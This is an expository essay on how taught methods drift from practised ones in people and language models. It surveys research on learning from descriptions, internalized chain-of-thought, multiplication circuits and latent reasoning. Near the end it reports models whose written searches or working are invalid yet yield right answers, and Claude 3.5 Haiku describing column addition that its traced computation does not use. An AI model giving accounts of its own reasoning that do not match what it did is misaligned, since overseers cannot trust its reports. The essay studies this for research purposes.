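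Experimenters can easily make the same mistake with practised skills. Someone who now adds by looking for digits that make ten may be able to describe that method well but answer questions about running totals badly. An experimenter who asks only about running totals would wrongly conclude that she doesn't know how she adds.

The typing experiments show the problem of sensitivity. Typists' scores rose from 57% to 79% when the experimenters asked about single keys, and the form of the question may account for much of the difference. Even the lower score is far above the 4% or so expected from placing the letters at random. Snyder and colleagues call typists' stated knowledge incomplete and inaccurate, which fits these results better than saying typists have none.

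But if a test gained sensitivity by closely resembling typing, typists could use their fingers to find the answers, as some did in Liu, Crump and Logan's experiment. The test would then measure what they can do rather than what they can state.

Siegler and Stern's experiment is open to a similar criticism because it relied on children's own accounts of how they had solved each problem. A child who had half noticed the matching fives might have said that she had added, but might have said no if the experimenter had asked whether she needed to add. That question could also have given her the idea, so it would be a poor one to ask after every problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence that children give outdated explanations than that they are unaware of the new method.

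### How long does the old explanation last?

To show that an explanation stayed fixed while the procedure changed, researchers need evidence of both the earlier and later methods. The table compares the main experiments on this point.

| Task | Evidence that people once followed the method | Evidence that they later did something else | What they said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 | Long solution times and visible calculation | Answers within 4 seconds | First the old method, then usually the shortcut within five trials |
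| Pound arithmetic | Reports and times during early practice | A switch in reports and times | Mostly the new method |
| Typing | None | None | Incomplete knowledge of the keys |
| Golf putting | None | None | Full general accounts, but fewer details of one putt |
| Teaching an operation | None | None | An account with steps missing |

Only the children in the first row clearly gave the old explanation after their method had changed. In Siegler and Jenkins's study of counting, a few younger children also said they had counted from one when they had started at the larger number. Together, these studies are good evidence of a brief delay between a child's first use of a new method and her report of it. They don't show that adults keep reciting a method for years after abandoning it.

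The golf and surgery experiments make a long-term mismatch between how experts explain a skill and how they perform it plausible. An expert can know how to explain a skill but remember little about her latest performance, so she may not notice when the explanation no longer fits. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first lesson and measure what they do separately from what they say.

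A recited rule isn't always a false explanation. In Allen and Brooks's experiment, people still seemed to use the rule for sorting animals, but the animals they remembered also affected their answers. The rule would have been an incomplete account of how they chose.

People may keep giving an old explanation for longer if they are rarely asked how they do something. Siegler and Stern's children had to say how they had solved every problem, so they had repeated chances to notice that they were no longer calculating. An accountant may go for years without anyone asking how she adds. If someone finally asks, it may be for help with a child's homework, and then the child needs to hear the school method anyway.

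## Whether a language model can learn to carry out a method from its description

In Anderson's theory, someone who has read about column addition but never added anything has only facts about it, and needs practice to turn them into rules, a process called knowledge compilation. Chen and Qu (2026), in *InvestPhilBench*, apply this idea to language models. They argue that text conveys descriptions, and that knowledge compilation requires a learner to use what she has read, which a model trained only on text can't do. If they are right, a model could explain carrying well without having a procedure for it that could drift from the taught method.

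InvestPhilBench is a set of questions about how famous investors make decisions. Warren Buffett, for example, first asks whether he understands a business, and rejects it if he doesn't. He has said that he doesn't understand pharmaceutical companies, so a model applying his method to one should reject it at that step. A model that goes on to discuss the share price has left out the first step.

The benchmark gives the argument little support. In an early pilot, scores were 16 percentage points lower on questions about an investor's whole procedure than on questions about what his principles meant. Four newer models showed no such drop. When Chen and Qu scored each step separately, the best models got about 0.77 out of 1 for reconstructing a procedure and about 0.6 for applying one to a new case. Chen and Qu call these results preliminary. The models also answered from memory, so a model that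 missed a step may never have learned that part of the description. The argument is about models that know the description but can't use it.

The argument also leaves out the many worked examples in the text. Learning to predict the 2 in the ones column of 614 + 438 is more like doing the sum and being corrected by a teacher than like reading about addition, although the network can get that digit right without carrying.

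### Which documents help with simple mathematics

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which documents matter when a model solves a problem. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and five million documents from the models' *pretraining*, the long first round of training on general text.

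Measuring a document's effect exactly would require removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results, which would take far too much computation. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated how each document had shifted the weights and how that shift had changed the probability of a given answer. A score of 1 means the document made the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points. The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although many answers to individual steps appeared in less influential documents.

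Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, ranked much higher. At least one such document appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others.

This is fairly good evidence that the models weren't just reproducing memorised answers, though five million documents are a small part of the pretraining text and rarer documents might have mattered more. It doesn't show what a model can learn from a description alone, because the influential documents included both general methods and worked examples. Some may also have helped by showing the usual layout of the steps. To isolate the effect of a description, researchers need a procedure with no worked examples in the model's training data.

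### Learning a program without seeing it run

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, used invented computer programs for this purpose. One of them, Blaankle, doubles a number and then removes any minus sign, so Blaankle of −3 is 6. A model can't guess what the program does from its name.

They trained models on two kinds of text, with a separate *loss* for each. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The declarative loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the program's code:

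declarative loss = −log P(code | a request for the program)

The execution loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer for a particular input:

execution loss = −log P(answer | the program's name and an input)

With natural logarithms, an answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. A model can reduce the declarative loss to close to zero by learning to recite the code, without learning to run it.

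The main experiments used 200 programs. The models saw examples of the first hundred running, but for the second hundred they saw only the code. Cook and colleagues tried two training orders.

| Order | First stage | Second stage | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and examples for the first hundred programs | Code for the second hundred | Running the second hundred |
| Retroactive | Code for all 200 programs | Examples for the first hundred | Running the second hundred |

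Descriptions alone were not enough. Before training, every model scored zero on the invented programs. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, still scored little or nothing after only one stage of the proactive order. After both stages, it answered correctly 37% of the time on programs it had never seen run. That score is low, but it shows that a model can learn to do something from a description of it, provided it has first learned how other descriptions relate to what they describe.

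Cook and colleagues also found that training on one description of a program could work as well as training on up to 100 examples of it. Both groups of models had already completed the first stage of the proactive order, which included 3,000 examples of how code leads to answers, 30 for each of 100 other programs. The finding therefore applies to learning further programs after that training.

The first stage gives the model something like the general rules for following instructions that Anderson's geometry student already had when she began her first proof. Like her, Qwen3-14B had no practice with the new material, so it may have recalled the code of the second hundred programs and followed it one step at a time. Cook and colleagues describe the programs as compiled into the weights, but we can't tell from right answers whether the model has compiled a program or is recalling its code and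 following it.

The models did better when they could write out intermediate steps, but larger ones could sometimes answer without any. A model that answers immediately can't be reading code it has just written out, though it might still do something equivalent in its activations.

Models learned the programs better from code than from prose, even when the prose described the same steps, though the difference was smaller for larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest this may be because prose is wordier and more ambiguous, or because pretraining makes models better at reasoning from code. Training worked well only when they varied the wording of the requests that introduced each program. Textbook methods are usually described in prose, so models may learn them less well than they would from code, but a popular method will at least appear in many wordings.

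In the retroactive order, the models first learned the code of every program and then practised running half of them. This also improved their performance on the programs they hadn't practised. Models that trained on worked answers mostly memorised them at first, and only later became able to run other programs. *Reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries a problem and receives a reward for a right answer, produced this ability sooner. It is also closer to what people normally mean by practice, and developers now commonly use it after pretraining. Chen and Qu's argument doesn't apply to a model trained this way, because it has done more than read.

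### Beyond arithmetic programs

Cook and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented grammars, which are rules for arranging words into sentences. Models trained on only one stage of the proactive order wrote valid sentences about as often as random strings of words would be valid. Models trained on both stages wrote valid sentences far more often, even though they had seen no example sentences from the tested grammars and wrote no intermediate steps. The effect therefore isn't limited to computer programs, but the grammars, like the programs, were short sets of formal rules.

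The benefit was smaller on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise. The models could already solve many of these before the extra training. The proactive order still produced the best scores, but the retroactive order did no better than practising the first set of problems without the descriptions.

Cook and colleagues also invented three ciphers based on well-known ones. In a simple cipher of this kind, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is especially common on the web, and a model that has seen many examples of it may be worse at other shifts. The researchers imitated this by training OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples with an uneven mix of shifts, and its accuracy then depended on the shift. Training on the cipher's code, after practice with LeetCode problems, made its accuracy depend less on the shift. Training on both the code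 and the uneven examples worked best.

The uneven examples could have taught the model something that works for common shifts but isn't the general method. A person who practises mainly on easy sums might develop a similar habit. The description seems to have counteracted this effect in the model, so descriptions can affect what a model does even when it also learns from examples.

### Instructions in the prompt

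A model can also read a method in its *prompt*, the text it receives before it answers. Cook and colleagues found that models ran a program more reliably when its code was in the prompt than when they had learned the code in training. The difference is like that between following an instruction sheet and having to remember it. Today, putting a particular method in the prompt is the safer way to get a model to follow it.

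A language model may not follow a method even when it is given a description of it. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which models failed at puzzles even though the prompt contained the complete solution procedure. Later work found that the results depended heavily on the design and difficulty of the puzzles.

Developers have started to write reusable instructions, called skills, for models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Think with Skills* (2026) treats turning these instructions into actions as something a model has to learn separately. Each of its training examples contains a skill, a plan in simplified code, and a record of the actions that carry out the plan. As in the first stage of Cook and colleagues' experiment, the model learns from examples how a description leads to an action.

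### The same procedure in code, diagrams and prose

A model that can carry out a procedure in one notation may fail to use it in another. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with planning problems in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* Suppose a cook needs 10 minutes to boil water and another 10 to cook pasta in it. Meanwhile, the cook makes a sauce, which takes 15 minutes. Serving then takes 2 minutes. The meal takes 22 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. Adding all the times gives 37 minutes, which is wrong because the cook makes the sauce while the water boils and the pasta cooks.

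Lin and colleagues wrote each problem as prose, as a graph listing which steps come before which, and as code with the corresponding data. They trained models on one form and tested them on all three. Training usually helped a great deal with the same form, but training on graphs or code didn't reliably help with prose. After training only on graphs, a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights could find the longest chain of steps in a graph, but when it got a problem in prose, such as a recipe, it added up all the times instead.

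The order of training made a large difference. The small model solved 78.2% of the prose problems after 40 rounds of reinforcement learning on graphs and then 40 on prose, but only 43.1% when the prose came first. After 80 rounds on prose alone, it solved 69.8%. After 40 rounds on code and then 40 on prose, it solved 38.2%, less than the 53.8% it solved after 40 rounds on prose alone.

Cook and colleagues found that code makes a better description than prose, but their examples were word problems, so the first stage taught the models how code relates to questions in prose. Lin and colleagues' models trained on code without that connection, so the two results need not conflict. A model that is good at bare sums might likewise use a different method for a word problem, so evidence about how it adds in one setting may not hold in the other.

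### Are explaining and doing separate inside the model?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that a model's ability to explain a method is separate from its ability to carry it out. In Zhang's main example, two models in use at the time correctly explained how to compare decimals but gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Zhang attributes this to training on next-token prediction, in which an explanation of multiplication and a multiplication problem are two unrelated pieces of text to predict.

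To look for the separation inside a model, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems in three ways. The first was an instruction, such as how to multiply 56 and 76 by first breaking up one of the numbers. The second was an equation, such as 56 × 76 = 4256. The third gave the same result in words, as the output of a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Zhang then recorded the activations that each version produced in LLaMA2-7B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta.

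On a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations, the instructions formed their own clusters, away from the equations and the word problems. Zhang acknowledges that t-SNE may miss some of the structure. But the average activations for each group, which don't depend on the map, showed the same pattern, with the instructions far from both of the other forms and those two closer to each other.

These results show that the model represents the three kinds of sentence differently. We would expect that whether or not explaining and calculating are separate, because instructions differ from equations in vocabulary, grammar and purpose. Recipes and sentences about finished cakes would probably form separate clusters too, even though the model cannot bake.

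Also, the equations and word problems already contained the answer. The model didn't have to calculate 4256, so the activations that Zhang calls execution may come from reading a finished sum. A better comparison would record the model while it worked out the answer and while it explained the method for the same numbers. The researcher could then alter the activations that seem to hold a step of the method, such as a carry, and see whether both the explanation and the answer changed. The distance between activations can't show whether the two tasks share a step, because the same weights process every sentence and could use the same information in both.

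Cook and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the strong form of Zhang's claim, that next-token prediction provides no way for a description to guide what a model does. In the second stage of the proactive order, the model was trained only to predict code, and it became better at running that code. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the link between a description and what the model does doesn't form automatically, since the second stage had little effect without the first.

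Models' behaviour gives better evidence that they can describe a method without using it. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini played a game in which competing sellers choose their locations. Under most conditions it described a correct strategy in about a quarter to a third of cases, but it acted correctly only once in 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and acted correctly in the same percentage. *Scaffolding the Strategist* treats this as closing the gap, but its table still lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition. Both figures could be right if the model described the strategy correctly in some cases and acted correctly in others. Equal rates of correct description and correct action therefore don't show that a model follows the strategy it describes.

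### Did the model ever follow the method?

The first of the three conditions for drift is being able to state the taught method. Cook and colleagues' models meet it more or less by design, because the declarative loss trains them to recite the code.

They come close to meeting the second, which is to have carried out the method. The models had no examples of the second hundred programs, so their right answers must depend at least partly on the descriptions. But a right answer doesn't show that the model went through the described steps. For example, Blaankle doubles a number and then removes any minus sign, and a model that removed the minus sign first would always get the same result. Written steps would be better evidence, though they can differ from the steps the model actually computed.

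The experiment stops once the model can run the programs, so it doesn't test whether the model later changes its method while still reciting the code. To test this, researchers would have to let the model practise the same programs for much longer, check whether its steps changed, and ask it for the code again.

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) hints at what longer training might do. Its models learned procedures whose outcome depended on completing certain steps in order. They could give the outcome when asked directly, before they could reliably apply the procedure to reworded or unfamiliar cases. With more training they applied it more widely, but they also began to give the outcome when steps were missing or out of order. This resembles the person in Anderson's example who no longer stops to ask whether to pull the lever. However, these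 models may never have checked every step, so they may have extended a habit to new cases rather than stopped checking.

The second condition is much harder to establish in ordinary pretraining, which has no separate stages for reading about addition and for doing it. Cook and colleagues mixed all their material into a single stage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This worked less well than the proactive order at first, but nearly as well when they repeated the code often enough. Pretraining text describes common textbook methods many times, so these descriptions may well influence how a model calculates.

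But a model might never follow the description at any point in training. It could learn one way of adding from the sums and learn the textbook explanation only as text. Its explanation would then differ from its procedure, as it would for someone who had drifted from the taught method, but the model would be more like the geometry students who never checked their rules' conditions. To show that a model had drifted, researchers would need a copy saved earlier in training and evidence that this copy added in the way the textbook describes.

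## What happens when a model is taught written steps that are then removed

Researchers can teach a model a method by training it to write out every step, then remove the steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) did this with multiplication in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* and called the procedure *stepwise internalization*. It is probably the closest a language model comes to practising a method it was taught. But people usually stop murmuring the steps without intervention, whereas researchers delete the model's steps and it has to adjust.

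### Deleting the steps a few at a time

The taught method is ordinary long multiplication. For 12 × 34, the pupil works out 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then adds them to get 408. Deng and colleagues had the model write each number backwards, ones digit first, which makes the digits easier to predict. The model wrote all the working at first, and the researchers then deleted it, starting from the left.

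| Stage | What the model learns to write after "2 1 × 4 3 =" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

If the full working has m tokens and the researchers have deleted s of them, training tries to reduce

loss = −log P(tokens s + 1 to m of the working, then the answer | the problem)

The deleted tokens no longer affect the loss, but the model must still predict the remaining ones correctly. To do that, it has to carry out the deleted steps in its activations or reach the answer some other way.

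Longer problems have far more working, so the researchers deleted eight tokens of it in each pass through the training data. When they deleted sixteen tokens per pass, a model learning to multiply seven-digit numbers never recovered. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, yet one model learned to multiply without the steps and the other failed.

Removing the written steps sometimes worked very well. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, under three kinds of training.

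| Digits in each number | Answers only | Steps taught, then deleted | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

On nine-digit numbers, the model that no longer wrote out the steps was also about eleven times as fast as the one that did. Training with the steps had clearly taught it something that training on answers alone had not, and the benefit lasted after the steps were removed.

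The model can't have kept the steps exactly as they were, though. The working for two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, far too few to go through the working token by token, so the network must do much of it in parallel.

Stepwise internalization was less successful with word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% of a set of school problems when it wrote out the steps, 51% after internalization and 38% when trained only on answers. Internalization hardly helped Microsoft's Phi-3, which solved 31%, compared with 28% when trained only on answers. Even GPT-2 Small still had to write out some of its working for eleven-digit numbers, but writing out only part of it was enough to be right more than 70% of the time.

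### Two ways to multiply 17 by 34

These scores don't show how the model multiplies once the steps are gone. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the workings of a much smaller network to find out. It had two layers, each with four *attention heads*. An attention head collects information from earlier positions in the text, giving some more weight than others.

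The researchers trained the network from scratch on about 80,000 products of four-digit numbers, deleting eight tokens of written working on each pass. It reached 100% accuracy on new problems. An identical network trained only on answers got under 1% of products entirely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A twelve-layer network did no better. GPT-2 Small reached 29% in Deng and colleagues' experiment, so this isn't a fixed limit on learning from answers, but that model had already been trained on ordinary text and used ten times as many products.

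Comparing two ways of multiplying helps show what the successful network might be doing. The taught method works by rows. For 17 × 34, it computes 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 30 = 510, then adds them to get 578.

A person could instead work by columns, multiplying single digits and adding all the products that belong in the same place:

- Ones: 7 × 4 = 28. Write 8 and carry 2.
- Tens: 1 × 4 + 7 × 3 = 25, and the carried 2 makes 27. Write 7 and carry 2.
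- Hundreds: 1 × 3 = 3, and the carried 2 makes 5. Write 5.

Both methods use the same four digit products, but they group them differently. The row method never produces 27, and the column method never produces 68 or 510. In general, if aᵢ is the digit of the first number in place i (counting the ones as place 0) and bⱼ is the digit of the second in place j, the running value for place k is

running value = (sum of every aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from place k − 1

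The last digit of the running value goes into the answer and the rest is carried.

### What the small network does

Bai and colleagues first changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured how much each network's prediction for each digit of the answer changed. In the successful network, each digit of the answer depended on the digits of the problem that ought to affect it. The network trained on answers alone had missed some of these links, especially for the middle digits, which depend on the most products. This explains why that network failed, but it doesn't show which method the successful network used, because any correct method would have the same links.

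At most positions in the text, each attention head in the first layer attends to just one digit from each number, so the network can store information about that pair at that position. When the network is about to write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the earlier positions where it stored information about the pairs it needs.

The hundreds digit of a product of two four-digit numbers depends on hundreds × ones, tens × tens and ones × hundreds, plus the carry from the lower places. The taught method puts these three products in three different rows. The second-layer heads fetch all three from the positions where the first layer stored them, along with the pairs that determine the carry, so the network seems to collect products by column.

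What the first layer stores isn't quite a product. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of their representations:

output = α × (representation of aᵢ) + (1 − α) × (representation of bⱼ)

This identifies the two digits but does not multiply them, since a weighted average of 7 and 4 is not 28. A later, nonlinear part of the network has to compute the product.

Bai and colleagues also trained a probe to read the running value from the second layer. It was much more accurate on the successful network than on the one trained only on answers. A running value such as 27 is a subtotal in the column method but not in the row method, so this result is further evidence for the column method. But the network may not use that subtotal, and it might also hold row totals such as 68, which the researchers didn't probe for.

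The network's way of representing digits doesn't appear in any textbook. Bai and colleagues could reconstruct its representations almost completely from a few waves that repeat every two, five or ten digits, known as a *Fourier* representation. Plotted in three dimensions, the ten digits form the corners of a prism with a pentagon at each end. The even digits are on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Digits that differ by five, such as 2 and 7, sit directly opposite each other. Repeating waves are convenient for finding the last digit of a total, because 7, 17 and 27 all land in the same place on them. This isn't drift, though, since long multiplication says nothing about how to represent a 7. (Some large pretrained models represent numbers in a similar way when they add.)

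### How much of the taught method is left?

| Taught step | What the trained network appears to do |
|---|---|
| Multiply the first number by one digit of the second to get a row | Pairs single digits, without a known row total |
| Shift each row into the right place | Fetches the pairs that belong in the same place |
| Add the rows, keeping a running sum | Forms a total for each column |
| Carry what doesn't fit in one place | Includes the carry in the running value |
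| Write the answer from the ones digit upwards | Does the same |

The model still multiplies the digits, aligns the products by place and carries in some form, but it apparently no longer forms the rows. The steps have changed, not only their speed, so this is a good candidate for drift.

It is harder to show that the network ever worked by rows. It saw the complete working only during its first pass through the training data, so it may not have mastered the rows before they began to disappear. Bai and colleagues report its accuracy only for the end of training, so their results don't show whether it had. Even a network that writes 68 and 510 correctly could be computing their digits in some other way.

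Another experiment suggests that the columns weren't a leftover from the taught steps. Bai and colleagues trained a third network on problems and answers with no written working, so it never saw a row. They also trained it to predict the running value at each digit of the answer. It reached 99% accuracy and developed a similar pattern of attention, although one of its heads attended to all the digits it needed at once. The extra training did encourage this network to work by columns, but nothing comparable encouraged the first network to do so. A two-layer network may have to work by columns when it can't write anything down.

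### Is multiplication hard, or only hard to write in a line?

Bai and colleagues blame the failure of answer-only training on *long-range dependencies*, meaning that a digit of the answer can depend on digits far away in the text. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that this difficulty comes from how the problem is set out, not from multiplication itself. A child doing long multiplication on paper looks at only a couple of digits and a carry at a time.

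As evidence, Wei laid out binary multiplication on a two-dimensional grid, where each cell starts with the product of one digit from each number. A *neural cellular automaton*, a small network that repeatedly applies the same learned rule to every cell, then moves the products diagonally to the edge of the grid, carrying digits along the way. Each cell requires information only from its neighbours. The automaton had 321 weights and was trained on numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied every test pair correctly, including pairs of 4,096-digit numbers, which took about 4,100 rounds.

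The layout alone doesn't explain this success. Wei tried five other networks on the same grid, including *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models. They learned a single round perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids. The grid also starts with the digit products filled in, and Wei trained the automaton on the correct next state of the grid. In effect, the automaton learned a written procedure one step at a time, and Wei never removed the steps.

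Bai and colleagues' description of their network still holds despite the objection, but we should draw a different conclusion from it. If each step is easy when there is somewhere to put the result, the network probably moved from rows to columns because it lost its working space, not because practice led to a better method.

### A case where the steps survive

A model can keep using the steps it was taught after it stops writing them out. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a transformer can learn to do this in a task called *parity*. The input is a list of n numbers, each either 1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of them, but the network isn't told which k. This is very hard to learn from answers alone, because a guess that leaves out even one of the right numbers is no better than chance.

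The taught steps arrange the secret numbers in a tree. With four of them, the network multiplies the first pair and the second pair, then multiplies the two results. A layer can do one of these multiplications by averaging two numbers and applying a fixed function φ to the average:

- Two 1s average 1, and φ(1) = 1.
- A 1 and a −1 average 0, and φ(0) = −1.
- Two −1s average −1, and φ(−1) = 1.

Deng and colleagues' method would delete these written results one at a time. Huang and colleagues deleted a whole level of the tree at each stage, so a problem with 16 secret numbers needed four stages instead of fifteen. They proved that a network with one layer per level can learn the task from a manageable number of examples, with an error that shrinks rapidly as the problems get longer.

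In another experiment, a four-layer network was trained on lists of 30 numbers, 16 of them secret. Its errors jumped each time a level of the written steps was deleted, then fell again, and it finished with 100% accuracy. Each layer attended to the two numbers that the taught method would have multiplied at that level. The network does all the multiplications on one level at the same time, but otherwise still follows the taught steps.

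However, the researchers had built much of this into the network. They decided in advance which layer would handle each level, prevented each position from attending to results at its own level or above, and left an empty position in the text for every deleted result. The network still had to discover the secret numbers. The proof shows that a network can carry out steps after their written versions are removed, but it is little evidence of whether an ordinary language model does so.

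### Where larger models keep their intermediate results

Some newer methods replace written steps with *latent reasoning*. Before it answers, the model feeds its own activations back in as input for several rounds, without producing words. One such method, CODI, trains the model to imitate a version that writes out its steps.

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested where these models store their intermediate results. In one problem, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13 balls in total. In another, she has 11 red balls left after giving some away. The researchers ran the model on both problems and copied part of its memory from the second run into the first. If that part held the number of red balls left, the answer should change from 13 to 11 + 8 = 19.

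Changing a model's stored information and observing its answer gives stronger evidence than a probe can. In a GPT-2 model trained with CODI, copying what two of the later layers had stored during the silent rounds was enough to make the model prefer 19 as its answer about 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced the later layers' stored information with that from an unrelated problem, the model preferred the correct answer to the original problem only 21% of the time.

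But the result did not carry over to other models. Ding and colleagues trained three more models in the CODI style that were also very accurate, and copying from the same two layers worked only 5% to 14% of the time. In a model with 8 billion weights, copying everything from the silent rounds had no effect, whereas copying what the model had stored while reading the question changed the answer every time. That model may have finished the calculation before the silent rounds began. Models trained in much the same way can evidently reach the same answers by different methods.

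Whether the model still works through the steps also depends on the length of the problem. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes tests of CODI on calculations in which each step depends on the one before. On short problems, the model formed the intermediate results in successive rounds. On longer ones it formed only some of the later results, and on the hardest it showed no sign of the steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds that different silent rounds did different work, and that some influenced later rounds directly, without going through those in between.

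### Teaching a model to write fewer steps

People who skip steps often skip only some of them and write out the rest. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to get Llama 2 and Phi-3 to do the same. One of their tasks was an algebra with unfamiliar symbols, based on a 1996 experiment by Blessing and Anderson on how people learn to skip steps. The others were adding numbers digit by digit and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns.

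The models first learned to solve each problem in full, using the number of steps stated in the prompt. The researchers then asked for solutions one or two steps shorter, kept those that gave the right answer, and trained again on these and the full solutions. They ran this cycle five times. At the start, Llama 2 got only 8% of the algebra problems right when it had to skip one step and 3% when it had to skip two. By the end, over 90% of its shortened solutions were correct.

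They also trained a version of the model on each round's solutions without telling it how many steps to use. The table compares Llama 2 after training only on full solutions with the version from the fifth round.

| Task | Average steps written | Accuracy on familiar problems | Accuracy on somewhat harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 85.9% → 90.7% |
| Addition | 2.86 → 1.46 | 100% → 99.2% | 0.1% → 14.0% |
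| Directions | 7.01 → 6.45 | 100% → 100% | 90.0% → 89.3% |

The model learned to skip steps without being told to, and lost almost no accuracy on familiar problems. The shorter solutions seem to have helped it with harder addition problems, since training for longer on the full solutions didn't produce the same improvement.

The model also often handled several digits in one written step, though it had been taught to take them one at a time. This resembles the merging of rules in Anderson's theory and is a borderline case of drift for the same reason. The model may still add digit by digit in its activations and just write less.

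Practice alone also didn't make the models skip steps. Liu and colleagues asked for shorter solutions and selected the successful ones. For addition and directions, even that wasn't enough at first, so the researchers had to supply examples with steps already missing. The experiment shows that a model can learn to skip steps when its training encourages it.

### When only the answer counts

Reinforcement learning often rewards right answers regardless of the steps the model writes. A model that first learned a prescribed procedure could therefore drift from it even if nobody deletes or shortens the steps. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 by 30 grid.

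The prescribed procedure was A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. It keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The models trained on complete records of this search, which listed every square that A* added to its list or finished with, followed by the path. A computer can check such a record line by line, so the researchers could tell exactly whether a model had written a correct search.

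The models then received reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. They found more correct paths, but their written searches didn't consistently become more accurate. In some cases, models trained on correct searches solved more mazes after this training but wrote fewer valid searches. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as a model's thinking, calls this unsurprising because the reward ignores what the model writes before the answer.

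Even before the reward stage, the models often gave a correct path after an invalid search. They weren't following A* reliably then, so it is hard to call these cases drift. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on searches that belonged to different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on the matching searches, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. If the wrong search is as useful as the right one, the model probably isn't using the written search to find the path the way A* does.

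Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, show that this can happen without any reward stage. They trained small models on artificial word problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees and the organs in each. Every training example had correct working and used at most 15 operations. On problems with 23, the models got 58% of the answers right, but the working was invalid for nearly a third of those correct answers.

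Some of these faults are less serious than they sound, because the checker rejects a step that takes a number from the wrong quantity even when the right quantity has the same value. A clearer result came from training models on working swapped between problems, as in the maze experiment. These models never wrote valid working but still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. They did little better than chance on the longest problems but solved nearly all those of up to four operations, so short problems evidently didn't require the written steps.

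To show drift, an experimenter would have to check the written steps before and after the reward stage, and show that changing a step changed the answer before that stage but not after it.

### Could these models have described their method?

Bai and colleagues' network can't describe in words how it multiplies, because it was trained only on digits and a few symbols. The same is true of the networks that learned parity and the models that learned only mazes. Studying them can help show whether a procedure changes, but not whether an explanation stays the same.

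Mistral 7B and Llama 2 had been trained on plenty of ordinary text before their special training, so they could at least have tried to explain their methods. Deng and colleagues could have asked Mistral how it solved a problem both before and after they removed the steps, but they measured only its accuracy and speed. Liu and colleagues counted the steps Llama 2 wrote and checked its answers, but they didn't ask it to describe its method either.

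## How language models add, and how they say they add

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When the researchers asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But their trace showed two parallel paths, neither of which was column addition.

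### Two paths to 95

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes two paths that a language model uses to add. One uses stored associations between sums and their answers to put the total at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

In the school method, the carry makes the answer 95 rather than 85. A pupil who forgets it adds 3 and 5 and writes an 8 in the tens place. Claude's calculation uses the estimate instead of a carry. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, since any number between 90 and 100 is nearer to 95 than to 85 or 105. A person could add in the same way, by thinking "a bit over ninety, ending in 5".

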